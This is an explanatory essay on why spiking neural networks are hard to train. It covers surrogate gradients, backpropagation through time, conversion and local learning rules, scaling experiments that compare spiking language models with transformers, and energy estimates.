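Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 should fire, but it receives only one input spike through a weight of 0.8. Its potential reaches 0.8, so it does not fire. With the loss ½(S − 1)², where S is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't, the loss is 0.5. Raising the weight to 0.81 changes the potential but not the output, so the loss is still 0.5. A large enough weight would make the neuron fire, but the slope of the loss is zero, so gradient descent does not increase the weight. As *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates, the loss of a spiking network has flat plateaus like this one.

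### Surrogate gradients

The usual remedy is to keep the true spike when the network runs forward and substitute a smooth slope when errors run backward. One choice is the slope of a sigmoid centred on the threshold:

dS/dU ← e^(θ−U) / (1 + e^(θ−U))²

In the example, θ − U is 0.2 and the formula gives 0.2475. The other two factors are dL/dS = S − 1 = −1 and dU/dW = 1, because the input spike has the value 1. The surrogate gradient is therefore −0.2475. With a learning rate of 0.5, the program subtracts half of that from the weight, which rises from 0.8 to 0.924. Repeating the step gives:

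| Update | Weight before | Spike | Loss | Surrogate gradient | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2475 | 0.924 |
| 2 | 0.924 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2496 | 1.049 |
| 3 | 1.049 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.049 |

The first update didn't lower the loss, but it brought the neuron closer to firing, and the second took it over the threshold.

The shape of the substitute slope seems to matter little. Eshraghian and colleagues recommend one based on the arctangent function as a starting point, and admit they "have no idea why it works so well." Networks with binary or low-precision numbers rely on a similar trick, which Geoffrey Hinton named the straight-through estimator and which treats the missing slope as 1.

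Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, partly explain surrogate gradients using a noisy neuron whose firing probability is a sigmoid of its potential. The neuron's expected output is smooth, and for a single neuron of this kind, the surrogate gradient is exactly the gradient of that expected output.

The match doesn't hold in networks with several layers. Gygax and Zenke show that surrogate gradients in these networks are generally not the gradient of any loss function, so they can't in general be thought of as the slope of a hidden, smoother loss, as the 2019 article had suggested. Training with surrogate gradients is therefore not guaranteed to reduce any loss. In practice it usually does make progress, including in the noisy multilayer networks that Gygax and Zenke trained.

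Small errors in the slope can also build up with depth, since backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) analyses this with sigmoid units, whose true gradient is available for comparison. It finds that a steep surrogate makes the gradient too large and turns it away from the true direction, increasingly so in deeper networks. A gentle surrogate makes the gradient too small. The sigmoid slope is never more than 0.25, so ten layers multiply an error signal by less than one millionth unless large weights or shortcut connections compensate. Conventional networks had the same problem, and the ReLU did much to reduce it because its slope is 1 for positive sums.

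Silent neurons also hinder training. The slope dU/dW equals the input, so a weight receives no update when the neuron feeding it doesn't fire, and if a whole layer is silent, none of the weights leading out of it change. In the example above, an input of 0 would have made the gradient zero with any surrogate. A silent neuron that still receives spikes can recover, but only slowly if its potential is far below the threshold, where the surrogate slope is tiny. Eshraghian and colleagues count silence among the most common reasons why a spiking network won't train, and they usually lower the threshold of the affected layers. Designers can also add a penalty to the loss for neurons that fire too rarely, though this works against the low firing rates that are supposed to save energy.

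### Training through time

A spiking neuron's potential depends on its own past, so a weight used at step 1 can affect a spike at step 10. The standard way to account for this is backpropagation through time, which treats the T time steps as T copies of the network, joined in sequence and sharing the same weights. It runs all the copies forward, sends errors back through the layers and time steps, and adds up each weight's effects across all steps.

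The backward pass needs every neuron's potential at every step to calculate the surrogate slopes, and the spikes to calculate the weight changes. The program therefore has to store them all, so memory grows with the number of neurons times T. A network with 10 million neurons that stores each potential in four bytes needs 160 megabytes per training example for four steps and 40 gigabytes for 1,000 steps. A conventional feedforward network of the same size stores each activation once.

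Long sequences also weaken the error signal. Each step back through a leaky neuron multiplies the signal by the decay β. With β = 0.9, about 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps. Related words in a text are often much further apart than that. Neurons with slower decay, or with thresholds that rise after a spike and take time to recover, can carry information for longer.

The reset makes the work sequential as well. Without it, a neuron's potential is a plain weighted sum of past inputs. For β = 0.9 and weighted inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, the potential at the third step is

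U[3] = 0.81x₁ + 0.9x₂ + x₃

A GPU can calculate such sums for all steps at once, as a matrix product. With the subtractive reset, the formula becomes

U[3] = 0.81x₁ + 0.9x₂ + x₃ − 0.9θS[1] − θS[2]

Now the program can't compute step 3 until it has computed whether the neuron fired at step 2, which depends on step 1. More processors don't help, because the program has to compute the steps in order.

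During training, each layer of a transformer can process all the tokens of a text together, because the whole text is already available. A spiking network that reads one token per time step needs 2,000 successive steps to process a text of 2,000 tokens. Even if both networks learned equally well from each token, the spiking one would get through fewer tokens in the same time on the same machine. Older conventional networks with internal memory, such as the LSTM, also had to process tokens in sequence, which was one reason why transformers replaced them in language modelling.

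### Conversion and spike times

Conversion avoids the missing slope by training a conventional network first. It works because the firing rate of a spiking neuron without leak approximates the output of a ReLU. Suppose such a neuron has a threshold of 1 and receives a constant input of 0.37. Over 4 steps it takes in 1.48 and fires once, a rate of 0.25. Over 64 steps it fires 23 times, a rate of about 0.36. The rate approaches the input as the number of steps, T, grows, with an error of at most 1/T. A negative input never produces a spike, which matches the ReLU's output of zero. An engineer can therefore copy the trained weights, replace each ReLU with a spiking neuron and scale the values so that the largest activation corresponds to one spike per step.

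Halving the rounding error takes twice as many time steps. Errors from one layer also feed into the next, where spikes may arrive in uneven bursts instead of a steady stream. A leak makes the match worse, because weak inputs then never reach the threshold. Eshraghian and colleagues judged a converted network very unlikely to match its original, though Gu and colleagues have since achieved a match with multi-bit signals. Conversion also doesn't reduce the resources needed for training, because a conventional network must still be trained on conventional hardware.

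Another approach keeps the spikes and differentiates their timing. In the example with two ramps, moving an input spike by 0.1 moved the output spike by 0.05. Changing a weight shifts the firing time just as smoothly, so backpropagation can use exact derivatives. The method began in 2002 with an algorithm called SpikeProp, and it is the only one that Eshraghian and colleagues credit with an unbiased gradient in multilayer spiking networks. Its weakness is that a neuron that doesn't fire has no firing time and so provides no gradient. Many versions also let each neuron fire only once. In Eshraghian and colleagues' experience, networks trained this way do less well than those trained with surrogate gradients, perhaps because errors have fewer paths to travel along.

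### Local learning rules

Local rules do without the backward pass altogether. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity changes a weight according to the delay Δt between the incoming and the outgoing spike:

Δw = A₊e^(−Δt/τ) if the incoming spike comes first (Δt > 0)

Δw = −A₋e^(Δt/τ) if it comes second (Δt < 0)

Touda and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Introducing Synaptic Scaling on Spiking Neural Network Learning*, set A₊ to 0.005 and A₋ to 0.0025, with a time constant τ of 20 or 60 milliseconds. When τ is 20 milliseconds, an incoming spike that arrives 10 milliseconds before the outgoing one adds about 0.003 to the weight, and one that arrives 10 milliseconds after it subtracts about 0.0015. The formula uses only the two spike times, not whether the network gave the right answer, so the rule finds recurring patterns in the input whether or not they help with the task.

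The rule is also self-reinforcing, because a stronger weight makes the neuron fire more readily, which strengthens the weight again. Touda and Okuno limited this by rescaling each neuron's incoming weights to a fixed total size and raising its threshold a little after every spike. Their neurons also inhibited one another, so that different neurons learned to respond to different images. They used the labels only after training, to record which class each neuron responded to most. With 400 such neurons and one pass through 40,000 images, the network recognised 88.84% of the MNIST digits and 68.01% of the images in Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing and accessories. The MNIST score is well below the 97.2% that spike timing combined with a reward signal has reached.

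Other rules bring in an approximate error signal. In e-prop, which Guillaume Bellec and colleagues introduced in 2020, each synapse keeps a running trace of its recent input. In the simplest case, the trace m follows

m[t] = βm[t−1] + X[t]

where X[t] is 1 if an input spike arrives. When an error signal reaches the neuron, the synapse multiplies it by the current trace. With β = 0.9, a spike at step 1 leaves a trace of 0.81 at step 3. If an error signal of −0.5 arrives then, the estimated gradient is −0.405. The synapse has assigned blame to a past spike without storing the past, so memory doesn't grow with T.

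Real-time recurrent learning does this calculation exactly, but it has to track how every weight affects every neuron. In a fully connected network of 1,000 neurons, that takes about a billion numbers. E-prop avoids storing most of them by ignoring effects that travel from one neuron through others and back. The resulting gradient is biased, and Eshraghian and colleagues report that e-prop performs worse than backpropagation through time. DECOLLE, another rule from 2020, gives each layer its own target so that errors never have to cross the whole network. But few tasks come with a sensible target for every layer, and a layer that meets its own target may be of little use to the next one.

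These rules have worked on larger problems than recognising digits. Bellec and colleagues used e-prop to recognise speech sounds in the TIMIT recordings and to play two Atari games, Pong and Fishing Derby, and networks trained with DECOLLE classified the hand gestures in the DVS-Gesture dataset. These tasks are still much smaller than classifying images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories or modelling language.

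Local learning and backpropagation have more in common than they appear to. Eshraghian and colleagues point out that backpropagation through time multiplies the influence of an earlier input spike by β for each time step that has passed. This gives the same exponential decay as the strengthening half of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, but the biological rule lacks the factor that reflects whether the spike helped.

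### Which obstacles come from the spikes themselves

Researchers who work on spiking networks can reply that they are already making progress on several of these problems. The clearest case is the reset, which *Parallel Spiking Neurons with High Efficiency and Ability to Learn Long-term Dependencies* (2023) removed, letting a GPU compute all the time steps at once. However, the new neuron combined the steps through a learned matrix and could draw on later inputs as well as earlier ones. A finished network of this kind therefore loses one of the main attractions of a spiking network, the ability to process a signal as it arrives. *PRF* (2024) instead separated the reset from the rest of the update so that both could run in parallel.

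In *Parallel Training in Spiking Neural Networks*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that the reset makes the neuron's response to its past inputs nonlinear and keeps the potential from growing without limit, but does neither especially well. If a neuron without leak has a threshold of 1 and receives a single input of 4, resetting to zero produces one spike and discards the rest of the input. Subtracting the threshold instead produces four spikes in a row, which obscure later inputs. They replaced the reset with a decay that depends on the current input, so the neuron can train in parallel and still run step by step afterwards. On sequences of 16,000 steps, it trained 25.6 times as fast as the parallel neuron from 2023, and networks trained on sequences of 2,000 steps remained stable on sequences of up to 30,000.

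The sequential bottleneck therefore came from one neuron model, and designers can remove it while keeping the spikes. Silent neurons are also manageable. Conventional networks have a milder form of the same problem, since a ReLU with a negative input sum also passes back no gradient.

The memory requirement is harder to avoid. It comes from keeping a state over time, so other recurrent networks share it. Huang and colleagues list methods that save memory by ignoring the links between time steps in the backward pass, but these methods lose some timing information. Using fewer steps also saves memory. With only one step, though, a leaky integrate-and-fire network has no dynamics to exploit and, as Nguyen and colleagues note, is the same as a conventional network with step-function units.

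Spikes, like any all-or-nothing output, lack the slope that gradient-based training needs. Surrogate gradients work around this well enough to train networks with more than 100 million parameters, but existing theory can't establish whether their errors matter more at the size of today's language models. In *Random Feature Spiking Neural Networks*, Gollwitzer and Dietrich (2025) avoid spike gradients entirely. They draw the weights of the hidden layers at random, favouring weights that separate similar inputs with different targets, and then solve directly for the output weights. The method forecasts time series accurately and gives ordinary training a better starting point, but they haven't shown that it can handle tasks on the scale of ImageNet.

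The most fundamental constraint is how little information a spike can carry, and no training method changes that. Yao and colleagues train with whole numbers, and Gu and colleagues use multi-bit signals. Both approaches relax the constraint, but they also make spiking networks more like conventional networks with low-precision numbers.

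## What training experiments show about the cost of spiking

Language models are useful for measuring how much spiking hurts performance, because the scaling laws of conventional language models provide a baseline. For years, though, spiking language models were too few and too small for a systematic comparison.

### SpikeGPT

In *SpikeGPT*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained what they believed was the first spiking network to generate language, in versions with 45 million and 216 million parameters. By their count, the larger version had three times as many parameters as any earlier spiking network, but GPT-3 was about 800 times its size.

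Because spiking neurons process text in sequence, Zhu and colleagues based SpikeGPT on RWKV, a conventional recurrent design, instead of a transformer. RWKV keeps running sums of what it has read, updating them with each new token and letting older contributions fade. SpikeGPT adds units that output only 0 or 1. It processes one token per time step, and training uses surrogate gradients in place of the slopes these units lack.

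Zhu and colleagues name three obstacles to training such networks at scale. Two are familiar from theory. Error signals fade over long texts, and neurons that fire too rarely stop learning. The third is that spiking layers pass little information to each other. A layer of 768 conventional units with 16-bit outputs passes on 12,288 bits per token, while 768 spiking units with one time step pass on 768 bits.

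SpikeGPT is only partly spiking. *SpikeDecoder* (2026), which presents a fully spiking model based on the GPT design, notes that SpikeGPT still multiplies ordinary numbers in places. Experiments with SpikeGPT therefore measure how much performance a partly spiking network loses, and a fully spiking one might lose more.

### A scaling study with conventional controls

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) ran the missing comparison by training SpikeGPT-type models alongside two kinds of conventional network, a standard transformer and an RWKV that passes on ordinary numbers instead of spikes. They trained all three on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with the same batch size, learning-rate schedule and evaluation, and tuned only the learning rate separately for each design.

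They used a method from the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which fixes a compute budget and divides it in different ways between model size and training text. A larger model costs more per token, so it reads less. With a budget of 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the spiking models gave these results:

| Parameters | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 58 million | 3.705 |
| 92 million | 3.528 |
| 139 million | 3.441 |
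| 215 million | 3.462 |
| 376 million | 3.563 |

The smallest model had too little capacity, and the largest used up its compute budget before it had trained on enough tokens. A parabola fitted to the results gives a best size of about 175 million parameters, trained on 0.95 billion tokens. Saunders and colleagues repeated this at four budgets from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, using 19 training runs of spiking models with 58 million to just over a billion parameters.

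The best size for a spiking model grew as C^0.56, where C is the training compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore 3.6 times as large and trains on 2.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5 for transformers, which means model size and text each grow by a factor of 3.2. Spiking models therefore seem to need added compute divided between model size and text in roughly the same way as conventional models, so a wrong division is unlikely to explain much of their lag.

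The exponent depends on what counts as a parameter. These models have a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, and the tables that translate tokens into numbers and back make up 15% to 67% of their parameters. Excluding both tables raises the exponent to 0.75, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported for transformers. The exponent also changes with the number of compute budgets in the fit: two, three and four budgets gave 0.45, 0.54 and 0.56. The similarity to transformers is plausible, but the estimates are not reliable to two decimal places.

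The main result is the lowest loss each design could reach at each budget:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Transformer | Conventional RWKV | Spiking RWKV | Cost of RWKV | Cost of spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.168 | 0.338 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 | 0.166 | 0.305 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 | 0.151 | 0.266 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 0.164 | 0.225 |

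About 0.16 nats of the gap between the transformer and the spiking RWKV comes from replacing the transformer with a recurrent design, and this part hardly changes with compute. The rest is the difference between the conventional and spiking RWKVs, which comes from spiking. Without the conventional RWKV for comparison, the whole gap would seem to come from spiking.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the text. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the spiking model's loss was 0.39 nats higher than the transformer's, so it typically assigned the correct token about two thirds of the probability that the transformer did. Spiking alone accounts for a reduction of about a fifth in that probability.

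### The gap in training compute

A difference in nats is hard to judge because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. A more practical measure is how much compute a conventional model needs to match the spiking model's loss.

The spiking model reached 3.061 nats with 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The transformer passed that level between its two smallest compute budgets, at about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs when interpolated on a logarithmic compute scale, which is 14 times less. The conventional RWKV needed about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 4 times less than the spiking model. Spiking therefore multiplied the compute needed by about 4, and the recurrent design multiplied it again by a little over 3.

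Saunders and colleagues also trained one much larger spiking model, with 2.44 billion parameters, on 7.1 billion tokens with a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs. They predicted a loss of 2.74 nats by extrapolating from the smaller runs, and the model reached 2.76, so the scaling law held for another factor of ten.

They trained no conventional model with that budget, but the transformer reached 2.671 nats with a tenth of it. By the same interpolation, the large spiking model matched a transformer trained with about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 17 times less compute. If it had reached the predicted loss exactly, the factor would have been 15. One run is weak evidence, but the compute gap with the transformer shows no sign of closing between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs.

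### Whether the cost of spiking falls with scale

Saunders and colleagues report that the extra loss from spiking fell steadily, by about 0.075 nats for every tenfold increase in compute. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero at around 10²² FLOPs, a small fraction of what Chinchilla used. Spiking language models would then lag only because nobody had trained a large enough one.

However, the paper's figures for spiking losses are inconsistent at the two middle budgets. Its comparison of the three designs lists losses of 3.482 and 3.296 nats, but the fitted minima reported elsewhere in the paper are 3.441 and 3.256, and the best individual runs reached practically the same values as these minima. The comparison therefore makes the spiking models look about 0.04 nats worse at these budgets than they were, and the paper does not explain the difference. The figures agree at the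 smallest and largest budgets.

Using the fitted minima throughout changes the trend:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Cost of spiking as reported | Cost using the fitted minima |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.305 | 0.264 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.266 | 0.226 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.225 | 0.227 |

On these figures, the gap in loss between spiking and conventional models narrows mostly between the first two budgets and not at all between the last two. It may have levelled off at about 0.23 nats, or it may still be narrowing slowly, since the best individual run at the largest budget was slightly better than the fitted minimum and would put the gap at 0.22. Four points are too few to tell, especially with only one run of each conventional configuration. Repeated spiking runs differed by no more than 0.003 nats, so chance variation is probably small, but an error of 0.02 in a single control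 would be enough to change this pattern.

Either outcome would make sense, because larger models are both wider and deeper. Wider layers carry more spikes per token, which eases the limit on how much information passes between layers, but added depth lets the errors of surrogate gradients build up over more layers.

Saunders and colleagues also fitted the spiking losses with a formula of the same form as Chinchilla's, and estimated that 2.6 to 2.8 nats of loss would remain at any scale. They warn against relying on the individual values, because they fitted five constants to only 19 runs. If the true floor were near the middle of that range, no spiking model of this type could match the loss of the transformer they trained at 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

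These results all come from small models on a single dataset, and Chinchilla's training used almost 60,000 times as much compute as the largest budget tested with controls. The firing rate also rose with the amount of text per parameter, approaching about 36%. A better-trained spiking model may therefore fire more often, which would reduce the energy savings that are the main reason to use spikes.

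### Training time and choice of neuron

FLOP counts also leave out how fast a GPU performs the operations. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) compares two ways of simulating the neurons in the same spiking transformer, with four time steps each, on eight gaming GPUs. The version that simulates the neurons step by step took 121 hours to train and averaged 66.3% on a set of language-understanding tests. The version that trains with whole numbers representing spike counts took 26 hours and averaged 65.7%. Simulating the spikes took almost five times as long and raised the average score by 0.6 points, so researchers who want larger models have a strong reason to train without them.

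The same experiments show an exception to the earlier observation that the shape of a surrogate gradient matters little. This transformer replaces the usual smooth weighting of tokens in attention with a rule that keeps only the strongest match. Like a spike, that rule has no useful gradient, so training needs a surrogate. The average score was 65.7% with the gradient of the smooth weighting and 40.4% with the gradient of a ReLU. The surrogate's shape may matter much more for choosing among many signals than for deciding whether one neuron fires.

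Silent neurons are still a problem in recent work. *SpikingLM*, a fully spiking language model, includes a scaling method designed to keep signals in a range where neurons stay active during training.

Training runs have also stayed small. *NeuronSpark* (2026) describes a spiking language model with 1.16 billion parameters trained on 2.1 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, roughly 1/40,000 of the compute used to train Chinchilla. In *SymbolicLight V1* (2026), Liu trained four 194-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens each and describes a "persistent quality gap" between spiking language models and transformers. Liu's design keeps a stream of ordinary numbers alongside the network's binary spikes, so the spikes have to carry less information.

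### Models with one spike per neuron

*Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (Zhao, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) trained larger models by using the timing of spikes instead of their number. Each neuron fires at most once in a time window, and the gap between its spike and the middle of the window represents a number. In a window of 1,000 milliseconds, a spike at 400 milliseconds could stand for 100 and a spike at 600 for −100. Earlier codes of this type could only represent positive numbers, but transformers use negative ones throughout.

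With this code, a spiking layer can reproduce a conventional linear layer exactly, as long as the values fit inside the window. Other parts of a transformer are harder to reproduce. One standard operation rescales a layer's signals to a common range. Zhao and colleagues split it into seven steps and used a small trained network to approximate the inverse square root it requires. In attention, they applied the usual weighting formula directly to membrane potentials.

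They trained spiking versions of two older conventional designs from scratch. The first was BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learns by filling in missing words. On language-understanding tests, the smaller spiking version averaged 80.5, against 84.0 for the original, and the larger one scored 82.3, against 85.3. They also trained two versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that generates text. The table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. LAMBADA is a test of guessing the last word of a passage, which usually requires the whole passage as context.

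| Test | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | Spiking version | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Spiking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 37.4 | 40.4 | 20.4 | 26.6 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 40.1 | 92.6 | 10.6 | 23.8 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 32.6% | 25.4% | 51.2% | 39.4% |
| Average accuracy on eight tests | 40.7% | 42.5% | 51.6% | 49.5% |

The average accuracies are close, but the spiking models are clearly worse at predicting text. Zhao and colleagues attribute this gap to rounding errors in spike times, which add up over a long passage. They think much of the gap doesn't show up in the multiple-choice tests because the candidate answers are short and easy to tell apart.

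The gap in WikiText perplexity also grew with size, from 8% in the small model to 30% in the large one, whereas Saunders and colleagues found that the performance penalty for spiking either shrank or levelled off. This comparison is less controlled than theirs, however, because the baseline scores appear to come from OpenAI's original models, which were trained on different web pages. The spiking models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, and its educational text may explain why they outscored the baselines on school science questions at both sizes. A conventional GPT-2 trained on the same text would be a fairer control.

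These models are less sparse than their name suggests. In the spiking BERT, about 80% of neurons fire in each window. Each spike also carries more information than in SpikeGPT, because its exact timing encodes a value. This makes the network easier to match to a conventional one, but a chip would have to measure spike times precisely enough to recover the values.

### SpikeLLM and conversion as quantisation

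The largest spiking language models are made by converting conventional models. In *SpikeLLM*, Xing, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied spiking neurons to Meta's LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They consider direct training impractical at this size because it relies on estimated gradients, and ordinary conversion impractical because it needs many time steps.

Xing and colleagues' solution treats spikes as a way to store numbers in few bits. An ordinary spiking neuron needs 16 one-bit time steps to represent 16 levels, while a quantised network needs one 4-bit number. Xing and colleagues merge several steps into one and send the spike count as a small number. Merging the 16 steps in groups of four leaves four two-bit steps, or eight bits in total. They then give several steps only to the channels whose values most affect the output, and one step to the rest.

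The SpikeLLM comparison is with a quantised network rather than the original model. With 4-bit weights and activations, the converted LLaMA-7B averaged 52.5% on reasoning tests, against 49.9% for a standard quantisation method. Extra steps for the most important channels thus preserve accuracy, but it isn't obvious that this requires spikes, since it amounts to giving some numbers more precision. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) points out that SpikeLLM keeps several non-spiking parts, including standard attention.

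### SpikingBrain 1.0

*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that a group centred on the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation made from Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional language model from Alibaba. One has 7 billion parameters. The other has 76 billion but uses only about 12 billion for each token. The group made the larger model by copying parts of the original network several times, so that the copies could specialise during further training.

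The conversion made two separate changes, the first to attention. In standard attention, each token is compared with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In the 7-billion-parameter model, half the layers compare each token only with those in a window of about 4,000 tokens, and the other half keep a running summary of fixed size. Pan and colleagues then trained the altered network on about 150 billion tokens to recover its abilities. Qwen2.5-7B had already been trained on 18 trillion, so conventional training supplied more than 99% of the text.

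The second change was the switch to spikes. For each set of activations, the method computes a threshold from their average size, divides every activation by it and rounds the result to a whole number. Suppose four activations are 0.2, −0.5, 1.3 and 0. Their average size, ignoring signs, is 0.5. If the threshold is set to half of that, 0.25, the whole numbers are 1, −2, 5 and 0. Multiplying them by the threshold gives 0.25, −0.5, 1.25 and 0, close to the original values.

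These whole numbers are the model's spike counts, and a GPU can use them directly. A neuromorphic chip could expand them into spikes. In the most compact code that Pan and colleagues propose, each time step stands for one binary digit. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so the neuron fires in the first and third steps, and the chip gives the third step four times the weight of the first. Negative numbers use negative spikes.

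Pan and colleagues' neuron works quite differently from a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has no leak, and during optimisation its subtractive reset reduces to one division and one rounding. No potential carries over from one token to the next, so the neuron's "time" only encodes a number. Gradients skip the rounding, much as they do when training quantised networks.

Adding spikes was a small part of the effort. For the 7-billion-parameter model, optimising the spiking scheme took about an hour and a half on one GPU, and 128 text samples were enough to calibrate it. Pan and colleagues report their main benchmark scores for versions that still used ordinary floating-point numbers. In a separate test, adding spike counts and 8-bit weights lowered the average score from 70.0 to 68.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 73.0 to 71.3 for the 76-billion-parameter model.

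The change to attention lowered accuracy more than the spikes did. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the floating-point 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.8, against 74.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. The spikes and 8-bit weights together lowered the score by about two more points. The new attention also produced the model's best-known result, a large speed-up on long texts. With an input of a million tokens, the model began its answer 26.5 times sooner than Qwen2.5-7B. The speed-up of more than 100 times at four million tokens relies on an extrapolated time for Qwen. Both figures come from GPUs, which gain nothing from skipping silent neurons, so they are evidence for more efficient attention, not for spikes.

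### SpikingBrain 2.0

The second version needed much less training. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, converted Qwen3-4B into a 5-billion-parameter model using 14 billion tokens of continued training, down from 150 billion for the first version. Producing this model and a version that also handles images took fewer than 7,000 A100 GPU-hours, or about nine days on 32 GPUs.

Of the network's 36 layers, 26 use running summaries, nine apply attention to selected blocks of text, and one keeps full attention. Pan and colleagues chose the nine by replacing one layer at a time and seeing where performance dropped most. They then trained the new network to imitate the original. After 3 billion tokens of training, it reached 96% of Qwen's MMLU score.

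After training on all 14 billion tokens, the new model averaged 66.3 on a set of general tests, about 95% of the Qwen3-4B base version's 69.6. It lost much more on some tests. The reasoning version solved 33% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, while Qwen's reasoning version solved 77%. Further training that compared the model's own answers with Qwen's raised its score to 47%. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of equally hard problems in their training data.

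As before, the 95% describes the model without spikes. A different set of eight tests separates the effects:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 |
| SpikingBrain 2.0, without quantisation | 63.9 |
| SpikingBrain 2.0, with 8-bit floating-point numbers for GPUs | 63.8 |
| SpikingBrain 2.0, with 8-bit whole numbers that can expand into spikes | 63.5 |

The spiking format loses only 0.4 points, hardly more than the ordinary 8-bit format does. This is expected because expanding each whole number into seven signed spikes preserves its value exactly. The model again processed long texts faster, producing its first word about ten times sooner at four million tokens. This speedup again came from the new attention running on GPUs.

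Pan and colleagues also explain why they gave up ordinary spiking neurons in SpikingBrain 2.0. Training a large model requires work that GPUs can do in parallel and signals precise enough for stable optimisation. Neurons with nonlinear resets and all-or-nothing outputs provide neither, so the team considers them "poorly suited to large-scale training". They hope to regain the benefits of spikes when the finished model runs. Although these researchers want brain-inspired computing to succeed, their assessment agrees with the theory and the 121-hour training run.

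### Running and training spiking models

SpikingBrain shows that a capable language model can keep most of its abilities when its linear layers receive small whole numbers, which a suitable chip could process as spikes. Models with tens of billions of parameters can therefore run with limited precision between layers. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replace dense matrix multiplications with sparse additions and report accuracy 4.2% higher than earlier spike-based language models. These accuracy results do not show how much energy such models save.

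As with converted image networks, this doesn't show whether a spiking network could have learned those abilities itself. SpikingBrain's knowledge came from conventional training on trillions of tokens, and its neurons lack the dynamics that make spiking networks hard to train.

The difference in training compute helps explain why the largest spiking models are conversions of existing models. Converting a parent model into SpikingBrain 1.0 took less than 1% as much text as the parent had been trained on. By contrast, Saunders and colleagues' results imply that training a spiking model from scratch takes about 14 times as much compute as training an equally good transformer, at least at small scale. At Chinchilla's size, a factor of 14 would raise the training compute from 5.9 × 10²³ to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Nobody knows whether the factor would stay that high, but few organisations would use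 that much compute to find out when they could convert an existing model instead.

Distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, lies between the two approaches. *SpikeOPD* (2026) uses one of Meta's conventional OPT models as the teacher for a spiking language model with four time steps. For each batch of text, the program runs the teacher, stores its attention patterns, internal signals and predictions, and then adjusts only the student, using surrogate gradients. This is a harder test than rounding the activations of a finished model, because the student has to learn with real spiking dynamics. But the method still needs a trained conventional network.

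## What energy calculations show

Low energy use is the main practical argument for spiking networks, but most papers calculate the saving instead of measuring it. Researchers typically run a spiking network on a GPU, record how often its neurons fire, and estimate how much energy it would use on a suitable chip.

### Counting operations

Energy calculations usually count arithmetic operations. For each connection, a conventional network performs a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies the input by the weight and adds the product to a running sum. A spiking network only adds the weight, and only when a spike arrives. Papers commonly assume 4.6 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) for a multiply-accumulate and 0.9 pJ for an addition. Both figures come from a 2014 talk by Mark Horowitz of Stanford University and apply to 32-bit floating-point numbers.

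If a spiking network runs for four time steps and 20% of its neurons fire in each, a connection carries 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 spikes on average. At 0.9 pJ per spike, this takes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 pJ. The same connection in a conventional network takes 4.6 pJ, so the spiking network appears to use 6.4 times less energy.

With five or fewer time steps, this method always gives the spiking network the lower energy figure. Even if every neuron fired at all five steps, each connection would use 4.5 pJ, less than the 4.6 pJ counted for the conventional network. The method also assumes that the conventional network uses 32-bit numbers and carries out every multiplication, including those by zero. A network designed to save energy would store the numbers in a few bits and might skip the zeros. And the method leaves out the energy needed to fetch weights, maintain membrane potentials and send spikes across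 the chip.

### Adding the cost of memory

Those omissions matter because specialised chips use most of their energy on memory access and communication rather than arithmetic, as Fono, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sustainable AI*, a survey of the mathematics of spiking networks. Their fuller formula includes four memory accesses for each connection in a conventional network: reading the input, the weight and the running sum, then writing the new sum. A spike needs three: reading a weight and a potential, then writing the potential back. The spiking network must also apply the leak to every neuron at every step, even when no spike has arrived.

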